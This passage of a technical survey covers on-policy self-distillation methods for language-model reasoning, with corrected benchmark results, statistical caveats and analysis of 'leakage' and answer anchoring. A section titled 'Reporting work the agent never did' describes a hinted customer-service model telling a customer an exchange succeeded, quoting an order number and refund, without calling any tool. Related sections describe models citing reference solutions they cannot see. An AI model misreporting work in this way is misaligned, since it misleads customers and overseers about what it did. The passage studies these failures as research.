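*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld et al., 2026) uses expert demonstrations as the hint. Its method, SDFT, is meant to teach a model new tasks without damaging what it could already do. The demonstrations come from a fixed dataset, and the update uses no verifier. Applied to mathematics with reference solutions as the demonstrations, SDFT is nearly the same as OPSD.

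One comparison by Li and colleagues is easy to misread. The method they label OPSD gives the teacher only the final answer, while the one they label SDFT gives it the reference solution. On the 2025 AIME, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 23.5% when the teacher had the solution, 24.4% when it had only the answer, and 28.1% when it had the answer and a successful attempt from the student's own group.

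Li and colleagues argue that an answer alone can't guide the reasoning much. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so each carries at most log(1000), or about 6.9 nats, of information, spread across around 500 positions per attempt in their analysis. They measured the average size of log(T/S) for the tokens the student wrote, which was 0.90 on one benchmark where the teacher had full worked solutions and 0.039 on AIME, where it had only the answer. The problems differed as well as the hints, so the hints may not explain the whole difference. A larger shift also isn't always better, because much of the gap in OPSD comes from style.

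### Training the teacher as well

In OPSD, the teacher has to use the hint well from the start because training never improves the teacher. Penaloza and colleagues found that less capable models often use hints poorly. Their method, π-Distill, trains the teacher and student together in one set of weights.

The teacher writes all the traces, so in this respect π-Distill is closer to STaR than to OPSD. With R for the reward a trace earns, training maximizes

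J = α · J_teacher + (1 − α) · J_student

J_teacher = E_T[ R ] − β · KL( T ‖ S )

J_student = E_T[ (S / T) · R ] − β · KL( T ‖ S )

where E_T is an average over the teacher's traces and β sets the strength of the KL penalty. The penalty looks the same in both lines, but the gradient differs. In J_teacher the student's probabilities count as constants, so the penalty pulls the teacher toward traces that the student might plausibly write. In J_student the teacher's probabilities are the constants, and the student moves toward the teacher. The ratio S/T corrects for who wrote the trace. It gives little weight to a successful trace that the student would almost never have produced without the hint.

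At α = 1, training improves only the hinted teacher, and the student benefits because it shares the teacher's weights. At α = 0, only the student trains, on traces the teacher can currently produce. At α = 0.5, both train equally.

Penaloza and colleagues tested this with hints made from a stronger model's actions. On travel planning, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 40.7%, 41.1% and 44.1% at α = 0, 0.5 and 1, compared with 27.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning. On customer service for a shop, scores fell as α rose, from 31.1% to 30.6% to 29.7%, but still exceeded the 23.9% for ordinary reinforcement learning. All three settings also beat a baseline that trained on the stronger model's full reasoning before reinforcement learning.

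With α = 0, a hint that makes the model worse at the start usually stays useless, because nothing trains the teacher to use it. With α = 1, the teacher sometimes learned to ignore the hint and became almost identical to the student early in training, which led to worse results than reinforcement learning without a hint. Across 16 combinations of model, task and hint, α = 0.5 came last only once, and Penaloza and colleagues recommend it when there is no time to test several values.

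### A second method called OPSD

Confusingly, Penaloza and colleagues also use the name "On-Policy Self-Distillation" for a different objective, which they tested alongside π-Distill:

J = E_S[ R ] − β · KL( S ‖ T )

Here the student writes the traces, as in Zhao and colleagues' method, but it also earns a reward, and the KL penalty runs in the reverse direction. In Zhao and colleagues' version, the optimal student matches the teacher exactly, including any mistakes. With a reward R, the optimal student's distribution is proportional to T · exp(R/β), which is the teacher's distribution T shifted toward traces that succeed. A larger β gives the reward less weight and keeps the student closer to the teacher.

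*β-OPSD* connects the two approaches by treating the original OPSD as the β = 1 case of a broader objective with a KL penalty. Other values of β give a target partway between a reference model and the hinted teacher. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, β-OPSD scored an average of 5.74 points higher than the original OPSD.

Penaloza and colleagues' version of OPSD scored 37.5% on travel planning and 27.3% on customer service with the 8-billion-parameter model. Both scores were higher than those of ordinary reinforcement learning and lower than those of π-Distill.

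| Method | Who writes the traces | Hint | Use of a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPSD (Zhao and colleagues) | Student | Reference solution | None |
| SDPO | Student | A successful attempt, or feedback | Only to identify successful attempts |
| SDFT | Student | Expert demonstration | None |
| π-Distill | Teacher | A stronger model's actions | Part of the objective |
| OPSD (Penaloza and colleagues) | Student | A stronger model's actions | Part of the objective |

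### What OPSD gained and what it cost

The best-known result for OPSD comes from the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the 2025 AIME. Its accuracy rose from 36.7% before training to 42.5% after 25 steps and 43.9% after 50, then fell to 40.6% after 75 and was 41.1% when the run ended at 100. The gain was 7.2 points at the best checkpoint and 4.4 at the end. Zhao and colleagues warn that performance can collapse if training continues past 100 steps.

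These are corrected figures. In the original experiments, the student's prompt lacked the chat format that Qwen3 expects, while the teacher's prompt had it. On March 18, 2026, Zhao and colleagues released code that fixed this and a second bug, and they reran the experiments. Accuracy before and after 100 steps was then:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 51.5 → 57.2 | 36.7 → 41.1 | 23.1 → 29.2 |
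| Qwen3-4B | 74.9 → 73.6 | 66.4 → 66.7 | 42.2 → 43.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.8 → 77.8 | 65.6 → 69.2 | 43.9 → 43.3 |

(HMMT is a mathematics tournament run by students at Harvard and MIT.)

The correction removes the paper's main evidence that a model must be fairly capable before it can teach itself. Zhao and colleagues had inferred this from the first version, in which the smallest model gained the least and finished slightly behind GRPO. In the corrected runs, the smallest model gained the most, at 5.4 points averaged over the three contests, compared with 0.2 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 1.7 for the largest. This doesn't show that self-distillation works better in small models, because the larger models started from higher scores and had less room to improve.

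OPSD saves tokens by using shorter attempts. For each problem, GRPO generated eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens, while OPSD generated one of up to 1,024. In the first version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues estimated that OPSD needed 8 to 12 times fewer generated tokens for comparable accuracy. They suspect that the early tokens matter most because the student chooses its approach there. However, in their own test, attempts of 2,048 or 4,096 tokens gave clearly better results over repeated tries than attempts of 1,024, which slightly complicates this explanation.

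Using fewer tokens does not necessarily make steps faster. Li and colleagues timed both methods on an 8-billion-parameter model with eight attempts per problem, and a step took 20.6 seconds with OPSD and 11.2 with GRPO. Writing and checking the attempts took the same time with both methods. The extra time went into the update, which needs a pass through the teacher and a comparison over the whole vocabulary. Robert and Qader cite these timings as the overhead of OPSD, but the timings don't reflect Zhao and colleagues' recipe, in which the model writes a single short attempt, saving most of the generation time. By Robert and Qader's account, a full run on the smallest model takes about fifteen minutes on four H100 processors. The overhead also depends on the implementation. Hübotter and colleagues compare only the 100 or so most likely tokens at each position, and report that SDPO steps take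 slightly longer than GRPO steps.

### Why thirty questions are too few

The version of the AIME used here has thirty questions, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues had the model attempt every question 12 times, for a total of 360 attempts. Its accuracy rose from 36.7% to 43.9%, or from 132 correct attempts to 158. Two questions that went from never solved to always solved would account for 24 of the 26 additional correct attempts.

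Repeated attempts reduce the effect of randomness in a model's answers on its score, but they don't add questions to the test. Robert and Qader cite evidence that, with one attempt per question, changing only the random seed can move a score by as much as 15 points. A smaller shift appears in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, where the untrained 8-billion-parameter model scored 68.3% on the 2025 AIME in the first version of the paper and 65.6% in the corrected one. That 2.7-point difference is larger than the 1.5-point gain that the first version credited to OPSD on the same test. The number of attempts per question changed from 16 to 12 between versions, and other settings may have changed too.

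Choosing the best checkpoint afterward inflates the gain. Suppose training had no effect and the five scores, one before training and four during it, were independent noisy measurements. There would still be an 80% chance that at least one of the later four beat the first. So 41.1% is a fairer figure than 43.9%, and for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the improvement on all three contests is better evidence than the result on any one of them.

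Two further problems affect mathematics benchmarks in particular. Some models saw older contest questions during their initial training, and some Qwen models improve even when the reward is random. Robert and Qader note that the Llama and OLMo families don't show this second effect. Nearly all OPSD results come from Qwen models.

The agent benchmarks have a similar problem. Penaloza and colleagues used 50 tasks to test whether training on a shop's customer service carried over to an airline's. Their version of OPSD scored 14.0%, and π-Distill with α = 0 scored 12.0%. The standard deviations were about 6 points across three training runs, so the 2-point gap is very weak evidence that OPSD transfers better.

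Li and colleagues tested more broadly whether self-distillation beats GRPO. Their answer-only version of OPSD scored higher than GRPO on all five benchmarks at both model sizes they tried. Its lead on the 2025 AIME was 2.8 points, which is less than one question, but on a set of 500 mathematics problems the smaller model scored 80.9% with OPSD and 78.4% with GRPO. A lead on 500 problems is much harder to attribute to two or three lucky questions. However, the ten comparisons come from the same few training runs, so they are not independent.

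## Why do models cite a solution they cannot see?

In *Self-Distilled RLVR*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) print part of a trace from a model they trained with OPSD. The model has to decide whether the mean of a sample of prices is within $1 of the population mean. Its prompt contains no solution, but it writes that "the reference solution uses 9 values" and assumes that the sample has nine prices. Later it reaches a result, objects that "the reference solution says 'No', which contradicts my calculation", and rechecks its work.

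The model takes a premise from the invented source and then doubts a calculation because of it. The trace would look normal to a reader who thought the model had a solution in front of it. This is explicit leakage, meaning text that refers to a hint or reference that its reader, or the model itself, cannot see.

### How the phrase reaches the student

It takes three steps for a model to end up citing a hint it cannot see. First, a model with a hint in its prompt reasonably mentions the hint. Training then pairs that text, or the probabilities behind it, with a prompt that lacks the hint. Finally, the trained model refers to a hint when it has none. The model makes a false claim about its own prompt only in this last step.

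How the citation reaches the student depends on the method. STaR and similar methods delete the hint from the prompt, but any mention of it stays in the trace. In OPSD, the citation reaches the student through the teacher's predictions. After "But wait, the", a teacher with a solution in its prompt may well give a high probability to "reference". Training then moves the student toward that probability, even if the student has never written the word.

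The wording probably comes from the teacher's prompt template. In Zhao and colleagues' version of OPSD, the template uses the words "Here is a reference solution" for every problem.

A teacher model can mention its hint constantly without the student learning to do the same, so a count of citations means little unless the reader knows which model wrote the text and what its prompt contained.

### Counting citations

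Some of the highest counts of these citations come from models that could see the solution. In *Steer, Don't Tell*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2026) started with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had stopped improving under reinforcement learning, and collected 197 problems that it had failed 64 times each. They put the reference solution in the model's prompt, had it write traces, and kept those that reached the right answer. They searched four traces from each of 147 of the problems for twelve phrases, such as "according to the hint" and "reference answer", and found an average of 26.35 matches per trace.

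More elaborate ways of generating the traces did no better. DAIL averaged 31.46 matches and Hinted Decode averaged 39.26. The DAIL result is disappointing because its two-copy procedure was partly meant to prevent such references, but it comes from researchers who used DAIL as a baseline for their own method.

These are counts of citations in training data. Wu and colleagues then trained models on the traces and resumed reinforcement learning. The 8-billion-parameter model reached 62.0% on three recent contests after training on the ordinary hinted traces, compared with 61.9% for continuing reinforcement learning alone. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the figures were 47.7% and 52.2%. Wu and colleagues didn't count citations in the trained models' output, so it is unclear whether the models learned to cite solutions they couldn't see and, if so, whether the later reinforcement learning removed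 the habit.

Yang and colleagues did look at trained models, using an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that reads images as well as text. They gave the teacher full worked traces from a much larger model. Leakage rose throughout 100 steps of OPSD, while accuracy on validation problems peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then declined.

Leakage was therefore already rising while accuracy was still improving, so any early harm from the citations must have been smaller than the benefit of training. The citations may or may not have caused the later decline, since anything that grows steadily during training will correlate with a decline near the end. Yang and colleagues don't define what qualified as leakage where they present these counts, so the level is hard to interpret, but the upward trend would probably hold under most reasonable definitions.

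*SpatialOPSD* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to answer questions about the layout of scenes, using summaries of a tool-using agent's work as hints. After ordinary OPSD, the leakage rate was 82.7%, yet average accuracy on two benchmarks had risen from 45.9% to 50.7%, so a model can improve despite heavy leakage by this measure. The leakage rate was lower, at 73.6%, when training skipped passages in which the student repeated itself or matched the hint's wording.

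But by leakage they mean that the student reproduces details of the hint, whether or not it mentions a source. Their training filter detects runs of at least 32 tokens, built from four-token sequences that occur in the hint but not in the question. If their leakage rate also depends on shared wording, some of it may arise because two good descriptions of the same scene use the same phrases.

The evidence from π-Distill is more indirect. Penaloza and colleagues noticed that a few tokens referring to the hint, including the word "hint", consistently had a very high KL divergence during training. In π-Distill the teacher writes the traces, so a high divergence there means that the teacher was using these words where the student gave them little probability. If the student had been picking up the habit, the gap should have narrowed. (Their final runs penalize these words, which made little difference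 to performance.)

| Source | Who wrote the text | Hint in the prompt? | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Model producing training data | Yes | Matches to twelve phrases | 26.35 per trace |
| Penaloza and colleagues | Teacher | Yes | Teacher–student divergence at words such as "hint" | Consistently very high |
| Yang and colleagues | Trained student | No | Count of leaks | Rises over 100 steps |
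| SpatialOPSD | Trained student | No | Details reproduced from the hint | 82.7% |

Several differences might explain why citations spread to the student in Yang and colleagues' runs but apparently not in π-Distill. Unlike plain OPSD, π-Distill rewards success, and when it trains the teacher, its KL penalty discourages the teacher from mentioning the hint. The hints also differ, and a list of tool calls contains less to quote than a full worked solution. Yang and colleagues also followed the original recipe in running OPSD at ten times the learning rate of their GRPO runs, so 100 steps could change the model a lot.

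### What a phrase list misses and overcounts

The average number of matches per trace doesn't measure the share of traces that contain one, because a model stuck in a loop can write "according to the hint" two hundred times in a single trace. Every output from DASD, one of Wu and colleagues' baselines, fell into repetition, and those outputs averaged 22.44 matches.

A phrase list also flags text that doesn't cite a hidden solution. The listed phrase "given answer", for example, matches "none of the given answer choices". If a textbook problem comes with a printed hint, a student model that decides to "use the hint" is following the problem's instructions.

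The omissions are probably more serious. "The official solution gets 42" and "we know this should come out to 42" both appeal to outside knowledge, but neither contains any of the twelve phrases. The list may also contain an error. One entry is "reference solution(s)", and Wu and colleagues state that their program searches for each entry literally. If the search includes the parentheses, it would miss "the reference solution says", the phrase in Yang and colleagues' example.

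Wu and colleagues recognize that a list can miss citations. For their own method, which restricts the hinted model to tokens that are also plausible under an unhinted copy, they had a GPT-5.6 model check every use of "hint" and "reference". Across 588 traces, it found nine citations that the list had missed. That is 0.015 per trace, the entire rate they report for the method, so the list seems to have found none. They didn't run this check on the other methods, whose counts may therefore be too low. Those counts are already more than a thousand times higher, so the missing check doesn't affect the comparison.

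### Reporting work the agent never did

A model can also use a hint in a misleading way without mentioning it. In *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Zou, Penaloza and colleagues (2026) tested models as a shop's customer-service agents, which have to use tools to read and change a database of orders. One type of hint contained a stronger model's actions on the same task, its reasoning at each step, and what its tools returned.

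In one episode, a simulated customer asked a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model to exchange some earbuds for the cheapest pair in the same order. The model replied that the exchange had gone through. It gave the order number, the price of both pairs and a refund of $26.48. All these details were in the hint. The model had not called any tools, and the order in the database was unchanged.

With this type of hint, the model made no tool calls in 33% of episodes. In 116 of those 130 episodes, it quoted an order number or a price from the hint. When Zou and colleagues removed the reasoning from the hint, the share of episodes without tool calls fell to 0.7%. An instruction-tuned model of the same size, given the full hint, made no tool calls in only 1.5% of episodes.

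The stronger model's account described looking up and changing an order, and the reasoning model may have mistaken it for a record of its own work. Something similar happened in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. When hints listed each action with its result, models began with the hint's *last* action in 52% to 97% of attempts. For example, they tried to put a pepper shaker on the counter before picking it up. When hints were a plain numbered list of actions, models began with the last one in at most 1% of attempts.

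The earbud reply never mentions a hint or reference, so it would score zero on Wu and colleagues' phrase list. But it is worse for a customer than an odd remark about a reference solution.

The model had the hint in its prompt in all these cases, so they don't show that a trained student would do the same. Zou and colleagues' training results suggest that the connection between what the hinted model writes and what the student learns is weak. Before training, the reasoning model completed 62.6% of the shop tasks. OPSD with the hint that led to invented reports lowered this to 51.5%. Leaving the reasoning out of the hint prevented nearly all of these reports, but OPSD with that hint lowered completion further, to 46.9%. The text a hinted model writes on its own therefore seems a poor guide to what OPSD teaches the student.

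### The loss no student can remove

Yang and colleagues explain leakage by the difference between what the teacher and student can see. Consider one position in the student's attempt. Let T_r(v) be the teacher's probability for the next token v when its prompt contains the reference solution r. Let M(v) be the average of T_r(v) over all the references that might accompany the question. The student's probability S(v) can't depend on r, because the student never sees it. For each reference,

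log( T_r(v) / S(v) ) = log( T_r(v) / M(v) ) + log( M(v) / S(v) )

Multiply both sides by T_r(v), add up over all tokens, and take the average over references. The final logarithm doesn't contain r, so the T_r(v) in front of it averages out to M(v). The result is

E_r[ KL(T_r ‖ S) ] = KL(M ‖ S) + E_r[ KL(T_r ‖ M) ]

The left side is the OPSD loss. KL(M ‖ S) is the loss against the average teacher, which the student can reduce to zero by matching that average. The remaining term is the *mutual information* I(Y; R | X) between the next token Y and the reference R, given X, the question and the text so far. It measures how much knowing the reference changes the prediction of the next token. The student doesn't appear in this term, so improving the student can't reduce it.

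Suppose the coat problem has two equally likely reference solutions. One calculates 25% of 40, and the other multiplies 40 by 1.25. At the start of an attempt, the teacher gives the token "25" a probability of 0.9 with the first solution in its prompt and 0.1 with the second, and the remaining probability goes to one other token. The average teacher gives "25" a probability of 0.5, and each version of the teacher is 0.53 bits from that average (the same quantity as the 0.37 in the earlier calculus example, which used natural logarithms). A student that gives "25" a probability of 0.3 has an average loss of 0.66 bits. Moving to 0.5 would remove 0.13 bits of that loss, but the other 0.53 would remain.

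Once the student gives "25" a probability of 0.5, it has done as well as it can, but the updates continue. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit for "25" is 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 when the teacher has the first solution, and 0.5 − 0.1 = +0.4 when it has the second. These cancel on average. Yang and colleagues argue that they don't cancel fully in practice, because each update changes the model that the next update starts from. In their view, what remains of the updates gradually teaches the model to associate questions with the contents of their references.

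This would give training two phases. At first the student is far from the average teacher, so the useful part of the update dominates and accuracy rises. Once the student is close, mostly the reference-specific part remains, so leakage grows and accuracy falls. Yang and colleagues also compared OPSD with distillation from a separate teacher that had no privileged information. The KL divergence fell steadily with the separate teacher, but with OPSD it dropped briefly and then leveled off near its starting value, as it would if most of the loss could not be removed.

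The decomposition is correct, but how much of the loss is irreducible depends on what counts as uncertain. A mathematics question normally determines its answer, so once the question is known, the answer adds no information in this sense, however hard it is to work out. If the hint is only the final answer, I(Y; R | X) is zero. The teacher has an advantage because it doesn't have to do the calculation, and the student can in principle catch up by learning to do it.

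Worked solutions raise the same difficulty. If a dataset has one solution per question, a large enough student could memorize them all and bring the training loss to zero. Yang and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that the reference remains uncertain for the student, which can neither see it nor derive it from the question. This sensibly describes a limited student, but this uncertainty shrinks as the student learns, so it can't be a fixed floor that is independent of the student's weights.

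Zou and colleagues tested a hint that was unpredictable. They changed ALFWorld to give each task its own secret key, which the agent saw only after completing the task, and scored the agent only on submitting the key. With the key in its prompt, a model scored 98.1%. Training the model by OPSD with that hint left its unaided score unchanged. Information that the student could never derive therefore did no visible damage, but this is a mild test because the key changed the teacher's predictions very little overall.

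### Why averaging keeps the phrase

The mutual information term has a more basic problem as an explanation of citations. The following argument is an inference from Yang and colleagues' formula, and they don't make it themselves.

Suppose that after "But wait, the" the teacher gives the word "reference" a probability of 0.2, whether its prompt contains the first coat solution or the second. The average teacher then gives it 0.2 as well. Knowing which solution the teacher has doesn't change the prediction, so the mutual information at this position is zero. All of the student's loss here is removable, and the student removes it by learning to write "reference" one time in five. A student with unlimited capacity would match that probability exactly. The student therefore learns the phrase through KL(M ‖ S), the part of the objective that Yang and colleagues treat as beneficial.

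The word that follows "the reference solution says", however, does depend on the solution. If the answer is "Yes" in half of the possible references and "No" in the other half, the average teacher divides its probability between the two, and a perfect student would do the same. The student would then cite the reference confidently while guessing what it contains.

A rising count of leaks is compatible with both explanations, but checking what the model attributes to the reference against the real one should help tell them apart. If training has taught the model to associate questions with their references, these attributions should match more often than the model's unaided guesses do, at least on training questions. If the model has mainly copied a way of talking, they should match no more often than those guesses.

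In an appendix, Yang and colleagues give an explanation close to the second one. They point out that if a teacher favors wording such as "according to the hint", OPSD will push the student to use that wording even though it adds nothing to the reasoning.

One of their experiments also fits it rather well. Alongside standard OPSD, they trained one variant that used only the teacher's most likely token as the target and another that applied the teacher's evaluation only to the student's most likely token. Leakage rose in all three versions, most with the teacher's top token and least with the student's. Yang and colleagues explain this order by "leakage bandwidth", the number of places where reference-specific information can enter the update. By that measure, the standard version should have leaked most, since it uses the whole vocabulary, so they add that the teacher's top token carries the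 information in a more concentrated form.

The copied-phrasing explanation predicts the order without the extra assumption. If "reference" is the teacher's most likely next word, with a probability of 0.4, the standard version teaches the student to write it 40% of the time. Using only the teacher's top token teaches the student to write it every time. The variant based on the student's top token doesn't directly push the student toward a word that isn't already its most likely next word.

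The direction of the KL divergence should matter for the same reason. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the teacher gives "reference" a probability of 0.2 while the student gives it 0.001. Forward KL pushes up the student's logit for "reference" about 36 times as hard as reverse KL does. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's own probability, so the student should pick up a new phrase much more slowly.

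Whether the teacher is frozen should also matter. A student that copies a frozen teacher's phrasing should level off at the rate at which the teacher writes "reference". In Yang and colleagues' formulation, the teacher shares the student's current weights, so as the student writes the word more often, the teacher may too, and the rate can keep climbing. They describe such a feedback loop for reference-specific information, but it would work equally well for a stock phrase.

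### The imitation gap

The underlying problem was known before it came up in language models. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a game about doors. In a version with five doors, one door earns 1 point but has a lock with a fixed code, which a player can learn by trial and error. Of the other four, one earns 2 points and three lose 2, and the good door changes every round. An expert who knows which door is good always opens it. A student who imitates the expert without that knowledge learns to choose among the four doors at random, and loses 1 point per round on average. The student doesn't learn to enter the code, because the expert never needed to.

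They call the shortfall the imitation gap. The student in this game matches the average expert perfectly, so KL(M ‖ S) is zero, but it still does worse than a player who ignored the expert and learned the code. Matching the average teacher therefore doesn't always improve the student, although Yang and colleagues' account of the first phase treats it as an improvement. A teacher with a worked solution has little need to test a doubtful step or try a second method, and a student that copies it may stop doing so.

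*Shaking the Foundations* (Ortega et al., 2021) helps to explain why a model might go on to rely on a source it has invented. The paper considers sequence models trained on records of an expert who knows something the models cannot see. The expert's actions are evidence of that knowledge. If an expert who knows where a prize is hidden opens the third door, the prize is probably behind it. A model that later picks the third door at random can draw the same inference from its own choice and continue as though the prize must be there. The paper calls this a delusion. Its solution is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, which are not evidence about the hidden facts.

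The trace about the sample mean looks much like this. When a teacher that has the solution accurately states that the reference solution's answer is "No", that statement is excellent evidence that the answer is "No". The student produced the "No" itself, perhaps as a guess, but then continued as if it had read it and began to doubt its own calculation.

On-policy training offers some protection, because the teacher also scores what the student writes after an invented quotation. A teacher whose reference solution has the answer "Yes" might predict a correction at that point. But the natural correction is "wait, the reference solution actually says 'Yes'", which would teach the student to cite the reference again.

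## What changes in the reasoning when the answer is known in advance?

A trace can depend on the answer without mentioning any source. For example, a model that has seen the price of the coat may take the right first step without considering another, and a reader of the trace could not tell that the model had seen the price. This dependence is called anchoring. Peng and colleagues propose three ways to measure it in traces that a model writes from a question and its known answer.

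### Three measures of anchoring

Let Q be the question, A the answer and R the trace. *Lexical anchoring* is the share of the answer's own words that appear in the trace:

A_lex = Σ idf(w) · min( count of w in R, count of w in A ) / Σ idf(w) · count of w in A

The sums cover the answer's content words, except those already in the question. The weight idf(w) is larger for words that occur in fewer answers. A score of 1 means the trace contains all of these words, and 0 means it contains none. The measure can fail on short answers. The answer to the coat problem, 40, is also a number in the question, so no words are left to count and the score is defined as 0.

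*Trajectory anchoring* is the average drop in uncertainty about the next token when the answer is visible. It uses entropy, H = −Σ p(v) · log p(v), which is 0 when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads out:

A_traj = average over positions of [ H(next token | Q, R so far) − H(next token | Q, A, R so far) ]

Suppose two continuations are equally likely without the answer, so the entropy is 1 bit. If seeing the answer changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, a drop of 0.53 bits. Peng and colleagues estimate the average drop from five positions in each trace, because computing it at every token takes a lot of compute.

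*Probabilistic anchoring* measures how well someone could recover the answer from the trace. With ℓ for the average log-probability per token of the answer,

A_prob = [ ℓ(A | Q, R) − ℓ(A | Q) ] / [ −ℓ(A | Q) ]

and negative scores count as 0. If a model gives "40" a probability of 1/4 from the question alone and 1/2 after reading the trace, the log-probability rises from −2 to −1 bits. The trace has removed half of the model's surprise at the answer, so the score is 0.5.

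A good derivation also scores high on this third measure, because it should make the answer predictable. The correct solution to the coat problem and the false argument that the two changes cancel out would both score close to 1. Peng and colleagues accept that valid reasoning predicts the answer and treat only a disproportionately high score as a warning.

The baseline for judging what is disproportionate is a set of traces that the same model wrote without seeing the answer. On a scale of 0 to 100, those traces scored 0.3 for probabilistic anchoring, while the median was 5.6 across four ways of generating traces with the answer visible. The comparison is useful here because the answers are long chatbot responses, and good reasoning about a request doesn't determine the exact wording of the reply. It would be less useful in mathematics, where a sound derivation determines the answer, so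 even traces written without seeing the answer would score near the maximum.

Trajectory anchoring separates the two groups more clearly. The average drop in entropy was 0.02 for traces written without the answer and 0.32 for traces written with it. (Telling the model to conceal the answer lowers the first measure but raises the second, while having it write an abstract outline first lowers all three.)

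Peng and colleagues also sorted traces by whether they scored above or below 50 on rescaled versions of the last two measures. With an ordinary prompt, 38% of traces were below 50 on both, which they label authentic reasoning. But they set 50 at the median of the methods they were comparing, so the other 62% weren't necessarily rationalizations.

Training on traces written with the answer visible can sharply lower a model's accuracy. After such training, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on the 2025 AIME fell from 70.0% to 33.3%. Anchoring may not be the only cause, since the training questions contained little contest mathematics and the model may have lost some of its earlier skill. On open-ended chat requests, where Peng and colleagues did test traces written without the answer, the scores were close, at 45.2 for those traces and 44.0 for traces written with the answer visible.

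### Shorter traces with fewer doubts

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, looked for the effects of knowing the answer on mathematics traces. They chose 100 problems that a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model solved in one to four of eight attempts. The model wrote traces for these problems with different hints in its prompt. The researchers counted the uses of ten words that often express uncertainty, such as "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "alternatively".

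| Hint in the prompt | Average score | Tokens | Uncertainty words | Per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Final write-up of a correct solution | 0.78 | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| Trace the model wrote earlier with the full solution in view | 0.95 | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full solution, including the thinking before the write-up | 0.98 | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

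The model wrote traces one-seventh as long when its prompt included the full solution, and it used about one-twentieth as many uncertainty words. Most of that drop comes from the shorter length, but uncertainty words also appeared one-third as often per token.

The "full solution" here includes all the thinking that a reasoning model did before its final write-up. When the hint was only the write-up, about 640 tokens long, the score still rose from 0.30 to 0.78, but the traces stayed almost as long and as hesitant as before. The fall from 13,054 to 1,873 tokens came when the model had a complete record of the reasoning to condense. A reference solution from a textbook or a contest is closer to the short write-up, so it may change the traces much less.

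One problem is to count the ways to place eight rooks on a nine-by-nine board so that none attacks another and all stand on the same color. Without a hint, the model considered inclusion–exclusion, wrote that it might get complicated, and tried several other ideas before noticing that the white squares split into two independent blocks. With the solution in view, it went almost directly to the split. Both traces reach the correct total, 40,320, and the second contains no errors. But a student trained on the second trace sees how to use the split without seeing how to find it.

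Kim and colleagues told the model to solve the problem from scratch and to include as much uncertainty as possible, but this helped only a little. With the solution in view, the model wrote 3,098 tokens and 31.4 uncertainty words, still far fewer of both than it wrote without a hint.

### What training on confident traces does

Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned one copy of the model on 800 correct traces written with the full solution in view, and a second copy on 800 correct traces written without a hint.

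| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.79 | 37.92 | 89.06 | 92.19 |
| Trained on unguided traces | 51.04 | 40.00 | 87.66 | 90.93 |
| Trained on solution-guided traces | 20.21 | 12.71 | 57.03 | 65.52 |

(The AMC is an easier contest that leads to the AIME, and MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems.)

Every trace in both sets ends in the right answer, so filtering by the final answer would not have prevented the loss. A drop from 92% to 66% on 500 problems is far too large to be noise. But the guided traces averaged about 2,000 tokens and the unguided ones about 12,000, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of fewer doubts from that of shorter reasoning.

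On-policy self-distillation moved the same model in the same direction. Kim and colleagues used SDPO with a frozen teacher and the full solution as the hint. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell by about 40%, while GRPO raised it from 54.7% to 56.0%. When the hint was only the final write-up, accuracy fell less but still ended below its starting point. GPT-5.4 counted every expression of doubt in the traces, including phrases outside the list of ten words. The average per trace was 21.4 before training, 24.4 after GRPO and 9.2 after SDPO.

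In one AIME problem, the task is to count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the rows and columns add up to given totals. The model trained with SDPO correctly worked out that each column's two digits sum to 9 and that the top row sums to 8. When it counted the possibilities, it left out the top-row condition and answered 1,000 instead of 45. It checked its work only against the example printed in the problem, which satisfies both conditions and so couldn't reveal the mistake. The GRPO-trained model kept both conditions and tested two further grids.

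To test whether losing the uncertainty words causes the damage, Kim and colleagues penalized the words directly during GRPO. Whenever the model wrote one of the ten words, they set the advantage for that token to −0.5 or lower, even in a correct attempt. No teacher saw a solution in this experiment. The traces became shorter and accuracy fell, though by less than with SDPO.

This is the best evidence that suppressing doubt does harm by itself. Kim and colleagues suggest that the effect was weaker because a model can express doubt in words outside the list. The solution may also do damage in ways that the penalty doesn't reproduce. The test doesn't show that the words themselves matter, because the penalty also shortened the traces, and "check" or "likely" can be part of an ordinary calculation. Penalizing ten equally common words unrelated to doubt would show how much of the damage comes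 from penalizing common words in general.

### Thinking models and long token budgets

In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) used OPSD with full reference solutions to train five models that reason at length before they answer, and kept thinking on during training. Average accuracy across AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 fell for all five models. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lost the most, falling from 37.2% to 30.8%, a relative loss of 17%. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model lost the least, falling from 61.2% to 60.4%.

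These results seem to contradict those of Zhao and colleagues, who reported gains for the same Qwen3 model. The main difference is probably the thinking mode, which they turned off for the student. When Kaur and colleagues turned thinking off during training and back on for the test, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy barely changed, from 59.1% before training to 59.0% after. With thinking on throughout, accuracy fell to 53.2%.

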